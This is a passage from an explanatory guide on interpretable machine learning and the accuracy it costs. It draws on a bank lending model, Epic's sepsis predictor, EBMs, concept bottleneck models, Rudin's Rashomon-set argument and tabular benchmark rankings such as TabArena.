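A test set usually comes from the same place and period as the training data, unlike the people the model will later assess. For example, the health-records company Epic Systems sold hundreds of American hospitals a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Patel and colleagues pooled three outside studies, covering 922,754 patients, and found an AUC of 0.65. At individual hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

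Epic built the model on records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The fall in accuracy was partly due to new patients, but also to differences in how sepsis cases were defined and timed. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated each from the moment a clinician acted. Singh's team used a clinical definition, dropped scores that came after clinicians had stepped in, and found an AUC of 0.63. Singh said Epic's figure was not wrong, but measured something that matters less to a hospital.

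Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reported AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases still varied from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many more cases than it expected.

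A hospital's accuracy target should also specify whether it applies to hospital stays or to single predictions, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version had an AUC of 0.86 when researchers counted each hospital stay once and 0.62 when they counted each prediction. At the level of single predictions, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

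The bank should test its model on the most recent year of loans and train it only on earlier ones. If defaults rise from 10% to 20% of borrowers, while defaulters and good borrowers each look the same as before, the bank can correct its forecasts without retraining. A formula that Elkan proved would change a forecast of 9% to 18%. If people with the same records start to behave differently, the bank has to retrain. It never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its test provides little evidence of the model's accuracy for applicants unlike those it has accepted.

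### What the AI Act asks

The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems for an "appropriate level of accuracy" and for consistent performance throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no minimum score (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The article will apply from the same postponed dates as the transparency rules (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

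The bank will then be able to look up what accuracy a supplier measured, but it will still have to work out what accuracy it needs. A hospital that relied on Epic's published AUC range would have been badly misled about how well the model performed on its own patients.

### Targets that are too high or too low

Suppose the bank has calculated that it can lend at its planned interest rate only if errors cost no more than 450 units per 1,000 applicants. It might write this target:

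Every year, the bank tests the model on 5,000 loans from the most recent year, none of them used in training. The error score counts 1 for each good customer refused and 10 for each default missed, using a cut-off of 1/11 for the forecast chance of default. The whole 95% interval for this score must lie below 450 per 1,000 loans. Among borrowers with forecasts between 5% and 15%, the share who default must be within 2 percentage points of the average forecast.

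A model that costs 400 units has a margin of about 35 on 5,000 loans, so it passes. On 2,000 loans the margin would be about 55, and the same model would fail because the test was too small.

Now say the thousand trees cost 400 units and the four-parameter formula costs 410, so both meet the target. If the bank had set its target at the best model's score, it would have saved 10 units that its business plan does not require, but it would have excluded the formula, which offers the simplest way to explain a refusal. The bank can still weigh those 10 units when it chooses between the two. A target above the ceiling is worse, because no model can meet it in a valid test. Ushio and colleagues point out that a score near or above the ceiling may be a sign that the developers trained the model on the test set.

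A model that does avoidable harm can meet a target that is too low. The bank could reach 90% accuracy by approving everyone, but this would cost more than twice what it can afford. Hospitals face a similar risk with sepsis alerts. Wong and colleagues compared both versions of Epic's model at cut-offs that caught 60% of cases. Of the patients flagged, 7 to 14% had sepsis with the first version and 13 to 26% with the second, so staff using the first version had to examine about twice as many patients to find each case. The study did not measure whether the newer version saved lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

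## Models that people can read directly

Now that the bank has an accuracy target and an explanation requirement, it makes sense to try interpretable models first. If one of them meets the target, nobody has to judge whether a post-hoc explanation is faithful. There are five main kinds of interpretable model for tabular data, and each can represent some patterns but not others.

### Linear and logistic regression

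The bank's four-parameter formula is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Linear regression uses the sum itself as the forecast of an amount, such as the money the bank will recover after a default. Training either model sets only the constant and the weights.

The reader sees one number per input. In the loan formula, each late payment adds 0.5 to the score, which multiplies the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) by exactly e^0.5, or about 1.65, for every applicant.

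The formula's simplicity is also its main limitation. It has to give the tenth late payment the same weight as the first, and it can't make the effect of one input depend on another. Suppose the bank lends in euros and Swiss francs, and borrowers mostly default when they earn in one currency and owe in the other. If all four combinations of income and loan currency are equally common, neither currency is related to default on its own, so logistic regression gives both a weight of about zero. An analyst could add a column for "different currencies", but only after suspecting the pattern.

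A linear regression with many inputs has a long list of weights. A variant called lasso penalises the size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables and found that lasso left fewer terms than ordinary linear regression, with no significant loss of accuracy.

### Integer scorecards

A scorecard is a weighted sum with small whole numbers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, gives this one for sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep:

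| Patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A doctor can work out the score without a computer, and considers a sleep test for anyone who scores above 1. A man of 62 with a body mass index of 32 scores 6. A woman of the same age and body mass index scores 0, but would score 4 if she developed high blood pressure.

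Making a scorecard by rounding the weights of a logistic regression can fail badly. In the survey's example, weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and so on become 5, 6 and a row of zeros. This discards many small effects that may matter a lot together. A program called RiskSLIM instead searches among whole-number weights for the card that minimizes training loss plus a fixed penalty for each line. It produced the 2HELPS2B score, which intensive care units use when deciding how to treat critically ill patients. In 2021, such a search could take an hour for a few thousand cases and tens of inputs.

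Like logistic regression, a scorecard can't represent the currency pattern unless someone adds a line for it. It also turns gradual effects into steps, so a patient gains four points on their 60th birthday.

### Decision trees, greedy and optimal

A decision tree can represent the currency pattern with two tests, one on the salary and one on the loan. The explanation of a forecast is the list of test results that led to it, and inputs not tested on that path had no effect. But everyone who reaches the same end point, or leaf, gets the same forecast. A tree with nine leaves can therefore give at most nine different forecasts, so it represents gradual effects poorly.

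Standard algorithms such as CART build trees greedily. They choose the question that best separates defaulters from other borrowers, split the records by the answer, and repeat this within each group, never changing an earlier question. In the currency example, the two questions separate defaulters from other borrowers only when used together, so a greedy algorithm might start with a much less useful question.

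GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) looks for the tree that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. There are too many possible trees to try them all, so the algorithm calculates a limit on how good any tree that starts with certain questions could be. If it has already found a tree better than that limit, it rejects all of those trees at once. When the search finishes, the result is provably the best tree. If the user stops the search early, the program reports how far its tree could be from the best, according to *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020).

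The survey shows a large gain on Monk 2, a classic dataset, where CART's 16-leaf tree was right on 69% of new cases and GOSDT's 9-leaf tree was right on 73%. The usual gain is smaller. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points better on average, and up to 10 points better on some datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found no gain in accuracy. Greedy trees predicted slightly better and trained in about a hundredth of the time, although GOSDT's trees were much smaller. GOSDT's proof covers only the training data and the yes-or-no questions that someone prepared beforehand, so it doesn't guarantee better forecasts for new applicants. The best reason to use GOSDT is that its trees are shorter to read.

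Babbar and colleagues also made this faster. They found that greedy choices do the most harm near the top of a tree, so their algorithm searches thoroughly there and greedily further down. It is over 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods, and its trees are almost as good.

### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for the form of a formula as well as the numbers in it. A program such as PySR combines inputs, constants and operations into candidate formulas, changes them at random, and keeps those with the best balance between low error and short length. For the money recovered after a default, it might find

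recovered = min(amount owed, 0.7 × value of collateral)

The reader sees the whole model in one line and can check whether it makes sense. This one does, because the bank can't recover more than the borrower owes, and forced sales usually fetch less than the market price. But the search might just as well return the logarithm of one input divided by the square root of another, which a reader could calculate but might not understand.

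A short formula also leaves out detail. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that symbolic regression was one of the two best interpretable methods on the 137 tables where the task was to predict an amount, but it did less well relative to other methods on longer tables. More search time did not help. The formulas stayed very short even when there was enough data to support longer ones, probably because the program penalised length too heavily.

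### Explainable boosting machines

The other leading method was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which replaces each weight of a linear model with a curve. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

E[y] is the forecast, which for a loan is the probability of default, p. The function g converts it to a scale on which the terms can be added. For probabilities, g is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the score in the bank's formula. The term b is a constant, each f_i is a curve for one input, and each f_ij is a grid of values for a pair of inputs. If every curve were a straight line and there were no pairs, the model would be logistic regression.

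The software described in *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) starts fitting with every curve flat. It takes one input, say the debt ratio, and fits a very small decision tree to the errors of the current forecasts, using only that input. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the debt curve, recalculates the errors, and moves on to the next input. It cycles through all the inputs thousands of times, in steps so small that the order of the inputs does not matter.

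Each tree uses only one input, so all the trees for the debt ratio add up to a single curve, which the computer stores as a lookup table. The bank's opaque model also consists of thousands of questions in small trees, but most of those trees mix several inputs, so they don't add up to one curve per input.

The algorithm then ranks the pairs of inputs by how much each pair would reduce the remaining errors, and fits the best few. The currency pattern would appear as a grid with high risk in two opposite corners.

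Suppose the bank trains an EBM and runs it on the applicant with a five-year-old account, a debt ratio of 0.4 and two late payments:

| Term | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.2 |
| Account age of 5 years | −0.1 |
| Debt ratio of 0.4 | +0.5 |
| Two late payments | +0.9 |
| Debt ratio and late payments as a pair | +0.2 |
| Total | −0.7 |

A score of −0.7 means a 33% risk of default. The constant alone would give 10%, about the average for all borrowers. The table is an exact explanation of the forecast because it contains the whole calculation. The curve for late payments might show that one late payment adds almost nothing and a second adds a lot, which logistic regression could not represent.

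An EBM normally can't represent patterns that involve three or more inputs, such as a currency mismatch that only matters for long loans. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the method can include terms for such patterns, but that the charts of the whole model leave them out. These terms are rarely necessary, and Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found that additive models can compete with opaque ones on tabular data.

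### How a readable curve exposed a false lesson

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

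This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so good that fewer of them died. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent those patients home without the care that had kept them alive. The researchers knew how to correct for asthma, but they rejected the networks and used logistic regression because they couldn't tell what other similar patterns the networks contained.

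Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with the method that EBMs implement. It covered 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died, and described each with 46 inputs. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (the average of many trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 |
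| Additive model with single curves | 0.854 |
| Additive model with single curves and 10 pairs | 0.858 |

The table doesn't include a neural network. The test set had only about 470 deaths, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, the additive model seems to have been at least as accurate as the opaque ones, and doctors could look at all 56 of its terms.

In the model, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier and more aggressively. In a later talk, summarised in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the old neural network had probably learned the pattern for chest pain too, without anyone knowing.

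A more careful accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care. A model that had learned the false lesson would score better than one that had not.

The repair is simple in an additive model. An expert can set the asthma term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, and leave the other terms alone. Deleting the asthma column and retraining might not work as well, because the curves for related inputs, such as wheezing, could pick up the same pattern. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes a similar routine for engineers, in which the most accurate EBM is trained first and experts then remove or add terms, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

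Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) considers the original version a good model for a health insurer, which wants to forecast deaths under the care that patients actually get. Readers also catch only the patterns that surprise them. Doctors noticed the asthma term because it contradicted what they knew, but they might have accepted a false pattern that looked plausible.

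### Where readability fails

Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. An additive explanation is exact only if it includes every term, but this model had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, far too many for anyone to read. The researchers therefore showed only the six terms that added most to a patient's risk. For one patient with a forecast of 93%, those six terms added about 1.5 to the score. The score has to rise by almost 5 to go from the average risk of 9% to 93%, so the six terms accounted for less than a third of the increase.

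Four of those six terms counted the same hospital stays, over the patient's whole history and over the last 12, 6 and 3 months. One more stay would change all four, so no single curve shows how much a stay matters. Any closely correlated inputs cause the same problem. Suppose the bank gets almost identical debt ratios from two credit agencies. Weights of 3 and 0, 1.5 and 1.5, or 5 and −2 would all give nearly the same forecasts, but someone who saw the weights 5 and −2 might conclude that debt reported by the second agency makes default less likely. An EBM takes the inputs in turn, so it tends to split the effect between them, which can make one strong factor look like two weak ones.

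People can also mistake the curves for evidence of cause. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement or a change of insurance might explain this, but they can't rule out a quirk of the data. The bank's refusal letters can be misread in the same way. The model might approve an applicant who cut their debt ratio to 0.21, but if they did so with an unrecorded loan from a relative, they would be no more likely to repay.

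Finally, people can read a model directly only if they understand what its inputs mean. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. Someone could fit a weighted sum to them, but nobody would learn anything from the weight of any single number.

### Concept bottleneck models for images

The main attempt to make image models readable replaces pixels with concepts that people use. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used about 36,000 knee x-rays that radiologists had labelled with an arthritis grade and ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The first part of the model estimates the concepts from the x-ray, and the second part calculates the grade from those estimates alone.

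If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur, they can correct the estimate and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing two of the ten estimates with the radiologists' labels. The root mean squared error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Without corrections, the knee model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best version of the method was wrong 20% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

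These models are only partly readable, because an opaque network still finds the concepts in the image. For the birds, the second part was a weighted sum that a person could inspect, but for the knees it was another small neural network. Someone also has to label the concepts in the training images.

A more serious problem is *leakage*, which happens when a concept estimate carries information beyond the concept itself. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even using just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed all the 4s and 5s, so the right answer for both concepts was always no, and the model should have done no better than a coin toss. But it was right 69% of the time. The concept estimates were numbers between 0 and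 1 that varied with the shape of the digit. For instance, a 9 might get a slightly higher estimate for "is a 4" than a 0 would, and the second part of the model could use such differences.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage about the outcome as

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the model's estimate of it, y is the outcome, and I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The paper describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts don't include, so training may lead the model to encode clues about the spread in its estimate of the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change what the model had inferred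 about the spread, and could get a worse recommendation.

One remedy is to train the two parts separately and pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Parisini and colleagues say that this prevents leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry a surprising amount of information about the digits. The remedy also lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete.

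*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so an accurate model often needs some leakage. On this view, leakage is harmless if the model still improves when people correct its concepts. That is reasonable for a user who mainly wants to fix mistakes, but it doesn't help the cancer doctor, who needs to know that the recommendation depends on something not on the list.

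Leakage is easy to miss because it does not make a model less accurate, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks for it by replacing all the model's concept estimates with the true values and measuring accuracy again. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on information hidden in its estimates. A hospital could include this check in its explanation requirement if experts have labelled the concepts in its test images.

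## Measuring what an interpretable model costs in accuracy

The bank now has several models that its staff can read, but it doesn't know how much accuracy it would lose by using one. This loss is the *accuracy gap*, the difference in performance between the best interpretable model and the best model of any kind on the same task. For data in tables, the gap was usually small until about 2025, but a new kind of neural network has since widened it. For images, speech and text, the gap has long been very large.

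### The dispute

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016 and illustrated it with a chart of performance against explainability. Deep networks were at one end, with high performance and low explainability, decision trees were at the other, and the remaining kinds of model lay on a slope between them. On this view, a buyer who wants a better explanation has to accept less accuracy.

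Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejected this view in the 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The chart's axes had no units, and its points did not come from any dataset. Rudin also thought it unfair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with neural networks from 2018. Her claim is limited to structured data with meaningful inputs, where she argues that complex models and much simpler ones often perform about equally well once the inputs are properly prepared.

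Rudin adds that a test on a fixed dataset misses part of the benefit of a readable model. Analysts who can see what a model has learned may find errors in the data, add better inputs and retrain the model, so the final system may be more accurate than an opaque one. This is plausible but hard to measure, and some of the benefit, such as correcting the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model, would never appear in a test score.

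The two sides also measure the gap differently. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose that always guessing the more common outcome is wrong 30% of the time and the best model is wrong 10% of the time. A simple model that achieves 90% of that improvement is wrong 12% of the time. Its supporters can cite the 90%, while its critics can cite its error rate, which is a fifth higher than the best model's.

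### Why noisy problems often have simple solutions

The main theoretical argument on Rudin's side concerns the *Rashomon set*, which contains all the models of a given class whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If F is the class of models, L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the best model in the class, the set is

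R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where ε is the margin. If this set is large, it is more likely to include a model that people can read.

Noise makes the Rashomon set larger. Suppose a simple rule works for all the bank's applicants except one group, which makes up 4% of them. The rule predicts that people in this group will repay, but most of them default. If 95% of the group default, the rule's errors on this group amount to 3.8% of all applicants, compared with 0.2% for a model that includes the exception, so the rule is 3.6 percentage points worse. If only 55% default, the figures are 2.2% and 1.8%, and the rule is 0.4 points worse. With a margin of half a point, the rule belongs to the Rashomon set only in the second, noisier case.

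Noise also makes the exception harder to learn. About 400 of 10,000 past loans would come from this group, so the standard error of their default rate would be 2.5 points. A true rate of 55% is only two standard errors from 50%. A flexible model that searches thousands of groups would find many that deviate this far by chance. If it treated them all as real exceptions, it could do worse than the simple rule on new applicants.

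*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Suppose that every model in the large class has a simple model within a given distance of it. If the Rashomon set contains some model and everything within that distance of it, then the set must contain a simple model.

But a bank can't easily check these conditions for its own loans, because nobody can list every model in a class as large as neural networks. The argument also depends on the margin of accuracy allowed, since half a percentage point may matter little to a small lender but be worth a lot of money to a large one. "Simple" here is a mathematical property, so a formula with few terms may still use inputs that mean nothing to a loan officer. The argument is much weaker when there is little noise. If the inputs almost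 fully determine the outcome, even rare exceptions are worth learning, and an accurate model may need thousands of them.

### Loans, reoffending and family surveys

The best-known evidence for Rudin's view comes from predictions about people's lives. In 2018 FICO, the credit-scoring company, released records of about 10,000 applicants for loans secured on their homes, and invited researchers to build an opaque model and explain it. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes how Rudin's team instead combined several small models, each of which a person could understand on its own, and matched the accuracy of the opaque models it had tried. The team won a special award from FICO, and the main prize went to a team from IBM that also used readable rules.

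This test favoured interpretable models because the inputs already captured much of what a flexible model might otherwise have had to learn. People in the credit industry had spent decades choosing inputs such as the number of late payments, and one of the 23 inputs was itself a risk score that combined other information.

Predictions of reoffending gave similar results. American courts have used a commercial system called COMPAS, whose formula is secret, to estimate whether defendants will commit another crime. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested it on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida:

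| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Nonlinear model with seven inputs | 65% |
| Logistic regression with the same seven inputs | 67% |
| Logistic regression with only age and number of past convictions | 67% |

COMPAS may be a fairly simple model that its owner keeps secret, so the comparison with the nonlinear model is better evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2017) similarly found that scorecards with a few lines predicted several kinds of reoffending about as well as opaque models did, using records of more than 33,000 people released from American prisons.

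The largest contest of this kind was the Fragile Families Challenge, discussed earlier. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues report in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020) that 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for about 4,200 families, using almost 13,000 inputs. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. A regression with four inputs, which the organisers had chosen in advance, did only slightly worse.

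In all three cases, even the best models predicted poorly, and the Rashomon argument implies a small accuracy gap under those conditions. These cases support Rudin's claim about noisy social outcomes, but they provide little evidence about tabular data where accurate prediction is possible.

### Wider comparisons on tables

Kruschel and colleagues tested a wider range of problems, using 20 tabular datasets. They compared seven kinds of additive model, the family that includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), with seven commonly used machine-learning models. They tuned every model, which took 68,500 training runs in total, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This rules out DARPA's slope as a general law, but opaque models could still be somewhat better on average, or much better on a particular dataset.

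Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, compared additive models with opaque ones at predicting which intensive care patients would die and how long patients would stay. The additive models' AUC was 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points lower than that of the best opaque models. The gap stayed small even when the additive models used only 2.2% of the available inputs, which makes them much easier to read.

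Additive models do worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, for example when a currency mismatch matters only for long loans. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies this as their main drawback, but describes them as competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

Obster compared models of bicycle traffic in four cities and found that the interpretable models that were easier to read tended to predict less well. This pattern did not hold among the black-box models.

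*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more tables, but it compares its 16 interpretable methods only with one another, so it can't show how much less accurate they are than opaque models. It is more useful for deciding which interpretable models to try. EBMs ranked first at predicting amounts, and simple properties of a table, such as how closely the outcome followed a straight line, helped predict which method would do better. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had only a slight lead and the other methods had no stable order. A second model that predicted the best method from the table's properties rarely did better than a constant guess. A bank that forecasts defaults therefore has to try several interpretable models on its own records.

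### What tabular foundation models changed

Kruschel and colleagues posted their study in September 2024, before most of today's *tabular foundation models* existed. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that has learned how to find patterns in a new table by training on a very large number of other tables, often artificial ones. The bank gives it the 10,000 past loans with their outcomes, together with a new application, and the network forecasts the new loan's outcome without further training.

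TabArena, a public ranking, compares these networks with older methods. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, describe how they examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept only 51. They removed duplicates, artificial data, tables with fewer than 500 training rows, and tables that nobody had published for a real prediction task. For most methods they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. In the October 2026 results, which Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce in full, the ranking covers 99 methods. Some of them are the same model with different amounts of tuning:

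| Method | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 17% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,368 | 18% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21% |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1,184 | 21% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 28% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 35% |

LightGBM is a widely used program for building boosted-tree models, the same type as the bank's thousand-tree model. "Ensembled" means that the final forecast combines versions of the model with different settings.

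*Elo* is a rating system from chess. Each comparison of two methods on a dataset counts as a game, and the more accurate method wins. If one method's rating is D points higher than another's, it should win this share of games:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. The tuned LightGBM is 148 points ahead of the tuned EBM, so it should win about 70% of the time. Kumo-Tabular is 737 points ahead of the EBM and should win almost 99% of the time. LimiX-2 is only 9 points behind Kumo-Tabular, and the margins of error are around 100 points, so Kumo-Tabular isn't clearly the best foundation model.

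Elo counts wins, however narrow, so a method that was always ahead by a tiny amount would have a very high rating. *Improvability* measures the size of the difference. It is the percentage by which the best method on each dataset reduces a given method's error, averaged over all the datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If the bank's EBM has an AUC of 0.90, its error is 0.10. A 21% reduction would lower the error to 0.079, so the best method would have an AUC of about 0.92.

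That 0.92 is for whichever of the 99 methods does best on the dataset, and no single method is always the best. The averages for classification tasks alone give a rough estimate for particular methods. If the tuned EBM has an AUC of 0.900, these averages imply about 0.904 for the tuned and ensembled LightGBM, 0.918 for Kumo-Tabular, and 0.886 for an ensemble of linear models.

On these figures, the gap between an EBM and well-tuned boosted trees is about 0.4 percentage points of AUC, within the range that Bohlen and colleagues found in intensive care. The gap between an EBM and the best foundation model is nearly 2 points. The 2024 finding of almost no gap was therefore broadly right for the opaque models tested, but it is out of date for a bank that can use the newest ones. The gap is also larger for forecasts of amounts. There the EBM's improvability is 17%, so if its typical error in forecasting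 the money recovered after a default were €300, the error would be about €250 with the best method and about €280 with tuned and ensembled LightGBM.

The table also shows the effect of tuning. A tuned EBM has a slightly higher rating than LightGBM with default settings, though the difference is within the margin of error. A bank that replaced a tuned EBM with untuned boosted trees would lose the ability to read the model and probably gain no accuracy.

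### Who made the comparisons, and what they leave out

Almost everyone who publishes these results has an interest in them. Cheng and colleagues work for Bairong, a Beijing company that sells AI services to financial firms, and their report introduces their foundation model, TabAbax. It ranks 11th, so they had little reason to exaggerate the scores at the top. Several of TabArena's creators develop AutoGluon, a free prediction package, and some work at Amazon. Others helped write models in the ranking, and one is affiliated with Prior Labs, which develops tabular foundation models. The TabArena team discloses these interests and publishes its code and results. It also worked with the developers of EBMs to set the tuning ranges for that method, which makes it less likely that poor settings disadvantaged EBMs.

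TabArena may not treat EBMs as the bank would. It averages eight copies of each tuned model, trained on overlapping parts of the data. For forecasts of amounts, an average of EBMs is still an EBM, because their curves can be averaged. For probabilities, this is true only if the bank averages the scores before converting them to probabilities, which may change the accuracy slightly. TabArena also uses each table without adding columns designed by an expert. Rudin's claim assumes carefully prepared inputs, so the ranking does not fully test it. Better columns could help every method and, as Erickson and colleagues acknowledge, could change the ranking.

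A bigger limitation for the bank is that TabArena splits its data at random, so it doesn't test whether a model can forecast a later year. A newer ranking, BeyondArena, has 142 datasets, including some that test models on later periods or on groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Cheng and colleagues report that Kumo-Tabular's lead over tuned and ensembled LightGBM falls from 547 points on TabArena to 279 on BeyondArena. It should still win about 83% of the time on BeyondArena, compared with 96% on TabArena.

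Prior Labs, which sells online access to its models, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that its new foundation model leads on several benchmarks. But older kinds of neural network, carefully tuned and ensembled, still performed better on data from later periods, on new groups and on very large tables. Much of this difference may be due to size, because many of the tables with later periods are also very large. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best older methods on later periods and new groups.

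The BeyondArena results cover 41 methods but no EBMs, so they don't show how far EBMs fall behind on later data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested a different kind of change, using cases whose outcomes fell in a range missing from the training data. EBMs remained among the best interpretable methods for predicting amounts, while decision trees did worse relative to the other methods.

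Foundation models may also have less of an advantage on very noisy problems. Before training TabAbax, Cheng and colleagues filtered out artificial tables whose outcomes were too hard to predict. They warn that this could make the model less accurate on real tables with weak signals, which are common in lending records.

### Images, speech and text

The gap is much larger when the inputs are pixels, sound or words. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun and colleagues reported that a weighted sum of pixels misread 12% of handwritten digits, while a neural network misread less than 1%. Photographs are harder, and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a weighted sum classifies about 40% correctly, compared with more than 99% for the best networks.

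The Rashomon argument gives little reason to expect a simple model to match the best accuracy on photographs. People agree about what most photographs show, so there is too little noise to make simple and complex models perform about equally well. A single pixel also has no meaning of its own, since a cat can appear anywhere in the picture. Speech is similar, because one second of a recording may consist of 16,000 numbers that mean nothing individually. No interpretable model transcribes ordinary conversation accurately enough to be useful.

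Interpretable models can handle some text tasks. To classify film reviews as positive or negative, a model can give each word a weight and add up the weights, which anyone can inspect. Such models are right about 90% of the time, compared with about 96% for large neural networks, so the interpretable models make more than twice as many mistakes. But word weights can't be used to summarise a loan file or answer a question about it, and no interpretable model does these jobs nearly as well as a large language model.

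Rudin disputes that image models have to be completely opaque. Rudin's group has built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs that the user can see. Their accuracy is close to that of ordinary networks. However, as with concept bottleneck models, only some of the calculation is readable, because an opaque network still determines which parts of the photographs count as similar.

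### Measuring the gap on one's own data

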